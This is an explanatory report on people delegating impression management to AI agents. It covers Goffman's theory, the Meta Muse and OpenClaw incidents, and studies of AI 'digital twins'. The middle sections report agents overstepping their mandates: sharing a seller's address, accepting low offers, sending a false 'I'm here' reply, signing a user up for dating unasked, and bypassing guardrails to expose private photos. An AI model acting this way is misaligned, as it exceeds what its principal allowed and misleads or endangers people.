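# Delegating impression management to AI agents: effects on self-presentation and control

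## What is impression management, and what does it mean to delegate it?

Impression management is the effort to influence how other people see someone or something. Companies do it for their brands, and campaign staff do it for candidates. Managing one's own image is usually called self-presentation, and nearly everyone does it daily, such as when choosing clothes for an interview or rereading a text message before sending it. Most people have always done this work themselves, but AI agents now do some of it for them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as sending messages, without that person writing or approving each one. The principal is the person the agent acts for, whose image is at stake. The audience is the people who receive the agent's messages and form an opinion of the principal.

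When people delegate impression management to an AI agent, it becomes unclear who controls the resulting impression and whether it resembles the one they would have chosen. The audience is also left unsure whom to credit or blame. Much of the available evidence concerns AI tools that help people write, and far less concerns agents that act alone, so this section should specify what a person gives up in each case, starting with what people do when they manage their own image.

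### Goffman's theatre

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the standard account in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956). When someone walks into a room, the others want to know the newcomer's status, competence, trustworthiness and attitude towards them. They can observe almost none of this directly, so they have to infer it from signs. In an example Goffman borrowed from William Thomas, a host lets a guest in without being able to prove that the guest won't steal the spoons. Because the others treat the newcomer well now in return for something they can check only later, the newcomer has good reason to influence the signs.

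Goffman described impression management in the language of the stage. People perform for an audience in a front region and prepare in a back region, where, by his definition, they knowingly contradict the impression they give "as a matter of course". In a restaurant, the dining room is a front region and the kitchen is a back region. Performers often work in teams. Waiters and cooks sustain a single impression, as do a couple giving a party, and any member could ruin it by telling the audience what goes on backstage. Much of a smartphone user's back region is a private inbox and calendar, and an agent needs to read both to answer messages well.

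Goffman's other distinction, between expressions people give and expressions they give off, matters even more for written messages. People give expressions chiefly through what they say. They also give off expressions, which others read as signs of something they did not set out to communicate. On the Shetland island where Goffman did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would listen politely to a visitor praising the local food while watching how fast he ate. She used his eating to check his praise because he controlled it less well than his words, and he was presumably unaware that it communicated anything. People can also fake the expressions they give off. Some neighbours who dropped in for tea put on a sociable face long before they reached the door, knowing that the household might be watching from inside the dark cottage. Goffman still expected the observer to keep the advantage, because he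 thought people were better at seeing through calculated spontaneity than at producing it.

In a text message, the words are the expression given. The four-hour delay, the missing exclamation mark and the slightly clumsy phrase are given off, at least to a reader who treats them as clues. An AI that writes the message controls both the words and how clumsy they sound, and an agent that also sends it controls the delay. A reader who takes a warm, unhurried tone as a sign of real feeling may then be responding to the software's usual style. Goffman thought the witness was likely to have the advantage over the person being observed, but that seems less certain here than in the face-to-face encounters he described in Shetland.

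Goffman also saw that a performance carries a moral claim that someone who signals certain characteristics ought to have them. In discussing misrepresentation in *The Presentation of Self*, he added that people who ask whether an impression is true often mean to ask whether the performer had the authority to give the performance at all. An impostor who plays a doctor flawlessly disturbs people more than one who does it badly. People also tend to find it worse to impersonate a specific individual than to pose as a member of some category. An agent that writes "I" on someone's behalf impersonates a specific individual, but with that individual's permission. The extent of that permission is therefore central. It is called the mandate here, meaning what the principal has authorised the agent to say, reveal and promise.

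### Wanting an impression and making one

Goffman said little about what goes on inside the performer. In *Impression Management*, the psychologists Leary and Kowalski (1990) reviewed the experiments that followed his work and concluded that the term covered two processes with different causes.

Leary and Kowalski divided impression management into two processes. The first, impression motivation, is how much a person wants to control the way others see them. It increases when the impression affects the person's goals, as it does in public or in front of a boss who hands out rewards. It also increases with the value of those goals, so an applicant tries harder for a better job, and when people believe their current image falls short of the one they want, for instance after an embarrassment. The second process, impression construction, is the choice of which image to convey and how. Leary and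 Kowalski traced that choice to five things: how people see themselves, who they would like to be or dread being, what their role demands, what the audience values, and what the audience already thinks of them. The two processes don't always occur together, since someone may badly want to impress others and do nothing about it.

Delegation separates motive from construction more thoroughly, because the principal keeps the motive while the agent constructs the impression. An agent with access to old emails can probably work out a fair amount about roles and what a given colleague values. The principal's self-concept and the kind of person they would hate to resemble are harder to infer from emails. The principal can't easily write all this down either, because much self-presentation is habitual. Leary and Kowalski describe an employee who tucks in a shirt and smiles on the way into the boss's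 office without noticing. They mention, following an earlier writer, that a third party can manage someone's impression, but nearly all the research available to them was about people managing their own, which is what their model describes.

### AI-mediated communication

Later theories of online communication also focused on people who speak for themselves. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy spelled out the assumption that agency stays with the communicator. Under this assumption, the message and the impression it makes express the communicator's goals, and the receiver takes them that way.

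When a technology only transmits messages, it is reasonable to assume that a message says what its sender wanted to say. Email removes the face and voice and gives the sender time to polish a sentence, and researchers had plenty to explain about how such properties change self-presentation. The hyperpersonal model, one of the best-known theories in the field, includes a sender, a receiver, a channel and feedback. Its channel can filter or delay a message but cannot compose one. Once software proposes the wording or sends a reply that nobody has read, researchers need an argument for assuming that the message says what the sender wanted to say.

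Hancock and colleagues named the new situation AI-mediated communication. They defined it as mediated communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve communication or interpersonal goals. The definition leaves out conversations with an assistant such as Siri, which represents nobody, and it leaves out feed-ranking algorithms, which affect communication only indirectly. Within it, cases differ along several dimensions:

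- **Magnitude** is how much the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to a whole new message.
- **Media type** is the medium it works in, such as text, audio or video.
- **Optimization goal** is the effect it aims for, such as making the sender seem attractive, trustworthy or dominant.
- **Autonomy** is how far it can operate without the sender's supervision.
- **Role orientation** is whose side it works on, since a receiver might also use AI, for example to detect lies.

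They also discussed synchronicity, meaning whether the AI intervenes in a live exchange.

Autonomy is the dimension that matters most here. Hancock and colleagues compared it to the relation between a principal and an agent, in which the principal hands some authority to the agent. Users of Gmail's suggested replies keep most of the control, since they can pick one of three suggestions, edit it or ignore them all. At the other extreme, Hancock and colleagues placed systems, then still mostly prospective, that would handle scheduling or even dating conversations unsupervised.

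Autonomy is how much an AI does without a person's involvement, which is different from magnitude, or how much of the communication it produces. A chatbot that writes an entire cover letter for an applicant to read and submit has high magnitude and low autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that sends two-line birthday greetings on its own initiative. Assistance and delegation differ in autonomy. In assistance, the AI helps with a message that the person sends, while in delegation the agent decides and sends. The distinction blurs in practice, because someone who approves forty drafts a day without reading them is effectively delegating, even though they formally approve each message.

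Klowait and Erofeeva (2025), in *The Presentation of Self in the Age of ChatGPT*, argued that AI fits Goffman's picture, entering working life as a prop in a performance that remains human. Workers let ChatGPT edit, summarise and write first drafts out of sight, then present the result as evidence of their own competence. That seems right about assistance, which happens in the back region. It fits delegation poorly, because a delegated agent keeps answering the audience when the person it represents is absent.

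### A declined dinner invitation

Suppose Maya's colleague Tom messages her to invite her to dinner on Saturday. She doesn't want to go, because she is recovering from a minor operation that she hasn't mentioned to anyone at work, and because she finds Tom's dinners too long.

If she writes the reply herself, she first decides whether to answer, since Tom would also read something into silence. She waits until Wednesday to avoid looking dismissive. She keeps the tone warm, leaves out the operation and promises nothing. The reason she gives, a family commitment, is a white lie. Goffman listed "potential guests" among the people who tell white lies, presumably to spare someone's feelings, and noted that few people find such lies shocking.

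Now suppose Maya asks an AI with access to her calendar to decline nicely. The AI writes that she is still recovering from her operation and would love to have Tom over next month. Maya deletes the mention of the operation, but she may well leave the offer to host because it sounds generous and is already in the draft.

In the last version, an agent handles Maya's messages. It reads Tom's invitation, finds the operation in her calendar and sends the same gracious reply within a minute. Maya learns about the reply on Monday, when Tom asks how she is healing and which weekend suits her.

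| Choice | Maya writes | AI drafts, Maya sends | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer | Maya | Maya | Agent, within any standing instructions |
| When | Maya | Maya | Agent |
| In what tone | Maya | AI proposes, Maya edits or accepts | Agent |
| With what reason | Maya | AI proposes unless Maya supplies one | Agent |
| Revealing what | Maya | AI proposes from what it can read, Maya can cut | Agent, from what it can read |
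| Promising what | Maya | AI proposes, Maya can cut | Agent, though Maya has to keep the promise |

The agent told Tom the truth about the operation, and was more honest than Maya would have been, but it did not present her as she would have presented herself. It disclosed personal information that she would have withheld, and it committed her to an evening she did not want.

Maya could take back many of the choices in the last two rows by telling the agent never to mention her health or offer dates. The agent would still handle the rest, so delegation can vary in degree from choice to choice. But to give these instructions, she has to foresee the trouble before Tom writes, whereas with a draft she only has to notice it.

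### Secretaries, ghostwriters and press officers

Wealthy people and officeholders have delegated their self-presentation for centuries. A secretary may decline an invitation without consulting the boss, but normally signs their own name, so the recipient knows that someone else chose the words. A ghostwriter writes as "I", but the client can usually read the text before it appears, which makes ghostwriting a form of assistance. A press officer speaks without a script, but to journalists who will remember a lie. An AI agent can write in the first person, as a ghostwriter does, and also act without consulting the user, as a secretary may.

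An agent also works faster and at a larger scale than any human staff could. Hancock and colleagues imagined a candidate for office using a bot to hold personal conversations with many voters. Similarly, an agent can answer all of Maya's colleagues before she has looked at her phone. It could therefore repeat a misjudgement in fifty messages, whereas a secretary would make it once and be told about it.

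The agent has no reputation of its own to protect, either, whereas a press officer who misleads people loses standing and perhaps a job. A product such as Muse has a reputation, but millions of users share it, and Tom is unlikely to think of it when he wonders why Maya never set a date for that dinner. Product design could change part of this, because an agent that writes from its own email address looks more like a secretary. OpenAI plans to give its personal agents, called Dots, their own addresses so that users can copy them in on conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

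### Personal agents in late 2026

Such agents reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people there and in Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, and that connecting it to email and calendars was a popular use, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). By early December, downloads averaged about 510,000 a day over 30 days, nearly double the rate of the first month, and seven-day retention had risen from 30% in September to 45%. 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) reported these figures from Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley, and counted eight countries with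 access. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) then announced the agent's arrival in the EU on 7 December. OpenAI's Dots, which can send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, required a $100-a-month plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI also switches them on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. These account and download figures do not show how many messages the agents send in users' names that the users never read.

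## Which decisions about their image do people lose control of?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Hoping to avoid bargaining, he let an AI agent, Muse, handle his listings for the day. Grantham-Philips reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) that he went into it "like a guinea pig". Muse both decided what to write and sent it, so this was delegation rather than assistance. Robb learned what Muse had been writing in his name only after a stranger had come to his building and left.

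### The keyboard sale

Before the buyer wrote, Robb had given his address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply without a new prompt each time, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Muse then negotiated with the buyer, accepted what Robb later called a lowball price, gave out the address when the buyer asked, and arranged a pickup.

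In *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026), Constantin described a screenshot Robb posted of a message from Muse, which is the source of the times given here. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account: "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out. Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer, again from Robb's account, and offered to try again another day. Robb said he heard about this only late that night.

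As far as the buyer could tell, Robb had by then given in on price, claimed to be at home while nobody came to the door, and finally apologised, though Robb had chosen to do none of this. The headlines were mostly about the address, which is fair on safety grounds, but the three-word reply was probably worse for Robb's image. The buyer might otherwise have put the missed pickup down to a mix-up, but the reply made Robb seem to be playing with him. Robb himself told Grantham-Philips that it was almost like "teasing the guy".

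Once he knew, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. Neither Constantin nor Grantham-Philips, who wrote about the case three weeks later, mentions Muse giving out the address again. This is only weak evidence that the instruction worked, because Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He and the buyer eventually made amends, and he said he would consider turning the agent back on.

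### What Robb had permitted

Robb and Meta disagreed about whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions. David Singleton, who works on Muse, first wrote on X that in similar reports the company had "consistently learned" that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until after the buyer had shown up. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he said he had learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton later said that Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes.

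| What Muse did | What Robb had permitted | What Robb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers without asking him | Standing permission to send Marketplace replies | The same |
| Gave out his address | The same permission, which covered a template containing the address | Muse would check first |
| Accepted an offer and arranged a visit | No separate approval; both went out as replies | Muse would check first |
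| Wrote that he was there | Only the sending of replies, and this one was false | Presumably that replies would be true |

Robb and Singleton can both be right. The permission covered a type of action, sending Marketplace messages, while Robb was thinking about what the messages would contain. He was happy for Muse to answer questions about a keyboard, but he assumed this did not extend to accepting an offer or inviting someone over. A chat message can answer a question, reveal an address or commit someone to being at home at nine o'clock, and the software sends it in the same way each time. A company that compares the agent's activity with the user's settings will find no breach, because the settings allowed more than Robb believed he had agreed to.

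The accounts differ slightly on where Muse got Robb's address. Grantham-Philips reports that he had already shared it on his Marketplace profile, while EconoTimes reports that he gave it to Muse when he asked the agent to handle inquiries. The second version helps Meta a little, since telling an assistant where pickups happen more or less tells it where to send buyers. Even so, Robb wanted to decide which buyer got the address and when, though he never objected to a buyer eventually receiving it.

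It is harder to argue that he had permitted the false reply. Muse described it to Robb as an auto-reply, so it may have been little more than a stock answer to a buyer asking whether anyone was in. A setting that lets an agent reply does not give it information about whether the user is at home.

Muse made a less debatable error in another of Robb's listings. It apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum price he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to Grantham-Philips without further comment. Robb says Meta intends to introduce a clearer permission prompt for Marketplace, which would help with the address but would not stop an agent from disregarding a minimum price the seller has already set.

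### A dating profile nobody had ordered

Robb wanted a listing and someone to answer the replies. AFP's *Hot bots* described in February 2026 how Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, got a dating profile he had not asked for.

Luo used OpenClaw, a tool that people download, connect to a model such as ChatGPT, and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. To explore what it could do, he told his agent to join platforms including Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents talk to each other. One that it joined was MoltMatch, where agents look for partners for their users. The agent made him a profile and began screening potential dates. The profile described Luo as someone who makes custom AI tools for people with a problem and then takes them on "a midnight ride to watch the city lights".

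Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". Better wording could have fixed that, but he still would never have decided to advertise himself as single. The person who delegates normally supplies the motive, but Luo's agent created an impression he had formed no wish to make, and did so in dating, where many people are careful about who knows they are looking.

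Whether he had authorised the sign-up depends on the meaning of "other platforms". Taken literally, the phrase includes a dating site, but most people would take it to mean places like Moltbook. A human assistant would surely have asked before signing an employer up to find a partner.

AFP also found a MoltMatch profile whose case is easy to confuse with Luo's. "June Wu", the third most wanted profile on the site with nine matches, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and used no dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account made with her pictures. The summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, which is labeled as AI-generated, attributes the use of the photographs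 to OpenClaw itself. If Chun is right, this was impersonation by a person rather than an agent exceeding its mandate, since Chong had never given one.

### Where control is lost

The two cases suggest that a principal can lose control when the instructions are unclear, the agent interprets them in a way the principal did not intend, the agent carries them out badly, or the principal does not see the result in time.

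Unclear instructions are the easiest to recognise afterwards. Robb could not tell from "Allow Always" what a reply might contain, and "other platforms" did not specify which ones. Nobody can list in advance everything they would mind, so it is hard to blame the user for this. To rule out MoltMatch, Luo would have had to think of dating sites for AI agents, which had only just appeared.

An unclear instruction does harm only when the agent misinterprets it. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, described the risk as an agent treating permission to reply automatically as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting. In Robb's sale, accepting an offer and telling the buyer where to go were sensible steps if the only aim was to sell a keyboard. The agent did not consider the other things Robb cared about, including whether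 he would be at home and whether he wanted a stranger at his door that night.

An agent can fail to carry out even an instruction that needs no interpretation, as happened with Robb's minimum price. Katie Paul of Reuters, who saw internal posts by Meta employees testing Muse in the week of its launch, reported another example. Someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. This was more a security flaw than a failure of self-presentation, but an agent that can accidentally access private photos can presumably share them by accident too.

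Delegation differs most from assistance in that people don't see the result before others do. Someone who reads a draft before sending it has a chance to catch a vague instruction, a strange interpretation or an error. Robb could have called off the visit if he had heard about it when Muse accepted the offer. Even at 9:15 he could have written to the buyer to explain. Once the buyer had gone, he could only repair the impression, and Muse had already started doing that without him. Luo also discovered his profile only after the agent had begun looking through candidates.

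For self-presentation, this last point probably matters more than the other three. A mistaken calendar entry does no harm if someone corrects it before the meeting, but an audience forms its impression when it reads the message. The principal can send a correction later, but the audience will judge that message too, and explaining that an AI wrote the first one may not improve their impression.

It is often hard to tell from the outside what caused an agent's failure. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, asked in AFP's report whether an agent misbehaves because of poor design or because its user told it to. He was discussing legal liability, but a user trying to prevent a repeat faces the same uncertainty, because rewriting an instruction will not help if the agent failed to follow a clear one.

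### Taking control back

Both stories reached the press because something odd had happened. Endacott studied more ordinary users doing a much more routine task, scheduling meetings.

Endacott (2024), in *Enacting machine agency when AI makes one's day*, interviewed people who used one of two AI tools to schedule meetings at work. The tools differed in autonomy, and one carried out its own decisions. Using that tool came close to delegation, as this report uses the term, within one narrow task.

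Endacott's central idea is machine agency, by which she means a structure that gives the technology the power to allocate resources. She drew on structuration theory, a school of sociology in which such structures exist because people keep acting in line with them. On this view, a scheduling tool gains authority over someone's week only as the user lets it book meetings and colleagues go along with the bookings.

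Users of both tools scheduled more efficiently and could use the tools to guide how other people dealt with them. A person who finds it awkward to refuse a meeting may be glad of software that offers next Thursday instead, and may come across as more organised than they are.

Users of the autonomous tool, though, said they used it to control their work, came to feel that it had too much control, and then acted to regain some. They had handed over their calendars deliberately. The tool was useful because it could make decisions without them, which is also what they later resisted.

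Endacott relies on what users told her, so her evidence cannot show how common the pattern is. It also cannot show that autonomy alone caused the pattern, since two different products will have differed in other ways. A badly chosen time slot does little harm, and users can easily notice it in their calendars. They may never notice a badly chosen sentence in a message to a colleague, in which case nothing would prompt them to take back control.

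### One manner for every audience

Even an agent that makes no errors can take over a choice people make all day about how to appear to different audiences. A manager may want to seem easy to reach to a new employee and hard to reach to a salesman. People usually keep their audiences apart, so that those who see one performance do not see the others, which Goffman called audience segregation. Context collapse happens when this fails and separate audiences merge. Researchers use the term mostly for social media, where a post written for friends also reaches the writer's boss and aunt, and the writer has to present one self that is acceptable to all of them.

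In her doctoral dissertation, *The Work of Identity Construction in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, Endacott found a related problem in scheduling software. She followed two tools from different companies from their development into use by working professionals. In the third of her three studies, one of the tools aimed at only a narrow range of outcomes and made it difficult for users to enact different identities at different times. For instance, a tool designed only to fill a calendar quickly would offer the new employee and the salesman the same slot in the same words.

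This differs somewhat from context collapse on social media because the salesman and the new employee remain separate audiences, and the uniformity comes from the sender. The uniformity may be harder to notice, since nobody sees the two messages side by side.

An agent that can read everything may also collapse contexts in the ordinary sense, by carrying information from one to another. In the earlier example of the dinner invitation, the agent passed news of Maya's operation from her calendar to her colleague Tom. The information may also be someone else's. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have sent.

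More capable agents may overcome this uniformity by keeping notes on each contact. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that Muse's internal instructions have it keep a profile of each of the user's contacts, with hourly updates on relationships, personal history and ways to strengthen connections. With notes like these, an agent could write differently to a sister and a landlord. But then the agent's notes, rather than Maya, would determine how she comes across to her colleague. Maya was also hoping for fewer dinners, while the instructions seem to be written for people who want stronger connections.

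### What makers and platforms decide

Meta wrote those instructions, and it also decides much else before a user gives any orders. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives said that people who must approve every small action start approving reflexively, which can undermine safety. They therefore designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to let lower-risk ones proceed once the user has authorised them.

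That reasoning is sound up to a point, but someone has to decide what counts as sensitive, and Meta made the initial decision. It describes separate checks for steps such as sending email and making purchases, as EconoTimes noted. But Robb was selling, through Marketplace messages. Software can probably recognise a purchase easily because it involves a payment step, whereas a sale agreed in chat is only a sentence. Whatever the explanation, Robb would have considered an invitation to his building sensitive, but the standing permission allowed it.

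People can also lose control of their image through default settings, even when no agent acts for them. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let anyone create pictures of a person from their public Instagram account. Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) reported that the feature was on for all public accounts unless people opted out, and that those whose faces appeared were not notified. Meta withdrew the feature three days after launch.

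Companies' terms and data policies also affect how much control users keep. Meta warns on its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". OpenAI lets users stop its Dots agents and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but does not automatically delete what the agent has already received, according to Grantham-Philips. An agent may therefore retain what it learned before the user narrowed its mandate.

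The role of commercial interest is harder to establish. Meta owns both the marketplace and the agent that sold the keyboard there, and it presumably prefers completed sales to sellers hesitating over a confirmation prompt. A dating site for agents needs profiles, and agents that sign up on a vague instruction supply them. The reporting on Robb doesn't show that Meta tuned Muse to close deals, and an agent simply trying to finish its task would have behaved in much the same way. Still, a seller whose agent gives in on price has reason to wonder whether commercial interest played a part.

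Companies other than the agent's maker can also limit what it does. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, and MoltMatch, by Chun's account, lets agents only swipe, match, message and tip. Limits on data access affect self-presentation because an agent can only reveal what it has been able to read. Apple announced new controls for its Mac operating system in October because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple named no product, but the announcement followed a report by Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in" and said it required two separate permissions, but Aten said he had granted neither.

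### How much instructions still decide

The principal's own choices still matter a lot. If Robb had kept approval for each message, he would have seen the accepted offer before the buyer did. If Luo had named only Moltbook, his agent would have had far less reason to join a dating site. Singleton's remark that Muse had been following direct instructions in earlier complaints also supports this, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders cannot check those cases. Endacott's users also managed to act against a tool they found too controlling.

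This is reassuring only to the extent that ordinary users can give the right instructions. Robb is a technology reviewer and Luo studies computer science, so both should have understood permissions and prompts better than most people. But both were experimenting, and each gave his agent more freedom than a cautious person might. Reporters also rarely write about the many errands that go well. In the posts that Paul saw, one Meta employee found Muse so useful for holiday logistics that it had become "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon.

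The cases do suggest that people find it easier to give a good instruction after something has gone wrong. Robb's rule about pickups was short and clear, and Muse might well have followed it from the start, but Robb didn't think of it until after the buyer had gone home.

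## Can an agent present people as they would present themselves?

Most people who delegate presumably want messages they would have been happy to send themselves. Fidelity is how closely the agent's presentation of the principal matches what the principal would have chosen. If Muse could have inferred Robb's rule about pickups from the information it already had about him, he would not have needed to think of it in advance.

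Fidelity has three parts. To decline Tom's dinner as Maya would have, an agent has to predict what she thinks (she doesn't want to go), sound like her, and judge what she would keep private (the operation). Researchers have mostly studied prediction, style and privacy separately, and have rarely let an agent write to anyone who mattered to the person it represented.

### How developers personalise an agent

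Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish agents that adapt to a user's preferences from AI clones, which are built from one person's data to replicate that person's voice and reasoning. Muse mainly adapts to its users, but like a clone, it speaks as the user whenever it writes "I" from their account.

Developers have four main ways to fit a language model to one person. The simplest is written instructions, such as "keep it short and never mention my health", which the software includes in the model's input each time. Instructions cover only what users have noticed about themselves and thought to write down. A second way is stored memory, where the software saves notes during use and adds them to later inputs. Notes lose detail, though it is unclear how much this matters. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) cites one project in which summarising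 interviews barely reduced accuracy, and another in which a summary did worse than the full record.

Retrieval keeps the original messages. The software converts each old message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the message that needs an answer, and gives the model the few old messages whose numbers are closest. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's messages, which changes its weights. Fine-tuning gives the user less control, because they can read and delete a stored note but can't remove from the weights what the model learned from emails written during a bad year.

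*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using about 72,000 of one volunteer's private messages from a ten-year period. Fine-tuning worked better for everyday chat, where brevity and habitual phrasing matter, while retrieval and memory worked better for opinions and preferences. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer about mysteries and science fiction, while the model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* in a less personal style. This difference makes sense, because software can find an opinion in a single old message but needs thousands of messages to pick up a person's manner. Combining the methods worked best.

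### Predicting what a person thinks

In the best-known attempt to predict individual people's views, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate the person, and asked it questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The study didn't test assistance or delegation, because the simulations only filled in questionnaires, but an agent that answers for someone also needs to predict what that person would say.

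The first version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85%, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). This figure is a ratio, not the percentage of answers that were right. Researchers divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1.0 means that the simulation matches someone's answers as well as that person does when asked again two weeks later (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026).

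Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, and their revised version gives the raw numbers. Simulations that used both interviews and survey answers chose the same answer as the participant 72.8% of the time, while participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. The first figure is about 92% of the second. But always picking the sample's most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, would have been right 59.3% of the time, or about 75% on the same scale. It seems fairer to say that personal data took the simulations about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency.

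Researchers at Columbia used survey answers instead of interviews to build "digital twins", simulations that predict how a particular person would answer. The dataset covers 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions, 88 of which the researchers held back for testing. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reported 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. The twins were worse at reproducing how people behaved in experiments, showing only about half of the behavioural effects, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026).

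In a harder test, Peng and colleagues then invited people from the same sample back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and had each person's twin answer the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, but the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

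The researchers also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The correlation averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.08 for the model without personal information.

| Test | What the figure measures | With rich personal data | Simple comparison | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, social survey | Share of identical answers | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |
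| Park and colleagues, economic games | Average error, lower is better | 0.29 | 0.28 (average choice) | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues, accuracy | Closeness on the answer scale | 0.748 | 0.734 (no personal data) | – |
| Peng and colleagues, correlation | Whether twins differ from each other as people do | 0.20 | 0.08 (no personal data) | – |

When an agent speaks for someone, accuracy matters more than correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7, while their AI twins answer 3 and 5. The twins rank the two people correctly, which may be all a market researcher needs, but each twin's answer is one point too high for the person it represents.

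The twins also did worse, with lower correlations, on questions where social desirability was an obvious concern, and they seemed to lean towards the more respectable answer. People already make themselves look better in surveys, and the twins apparently exaggerated this. An agent with this tendency would make its principal seem blander and nicer than they intended, though some principals might not mind.

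One distortion the Columbia group found is that twins resemble the underlying model more than the person. Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging on this point. A simulation given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61%. When it was also given interviews and surveys, it agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%.

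A better model may explain part of the difference between the two groups' findings, and the choice of questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues estimated that participants had stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The Columbia studies often asked about things that the earlier questionnaires had not covered. An agent will therefore probably do well on subjects that its principal often discusses and give generic opinions on others.

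Interviews didn't help at all with the economic games, which involved choices about real money, and the simulations did no better there than guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This is a problem for an agent that negotiates, since Muse could not have learned from Robb's views on fairness how low he would go on the price of a keyboard.

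### Sounding like the person

A simulation can predict someone's views without picking up how they talk, so style needs to be tested separately. When Park and colleagues replaced the interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could imitate ordinary writers rather than famous ones. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write. This resembles writing on a person's behalf, although the writers never saw the results. Authorship-recognition software then compared each imitation with the person's real text, and classified the two as by the same author about 96% of the time for emails, 50 to 66% for Reddit posts, and around 20% for blogs. The email score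 overstates how well the models imitated each writer, because those that the researchers also ran without writing samples still reached about 85%. A shared topic was evidently enough to mislead the software much of the time. Giving the models more samples, up to ten, made little difference.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. It gave each model three reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. For five of the six models, at most 3% of the generated reviews were close enough in style to pass as that person's.

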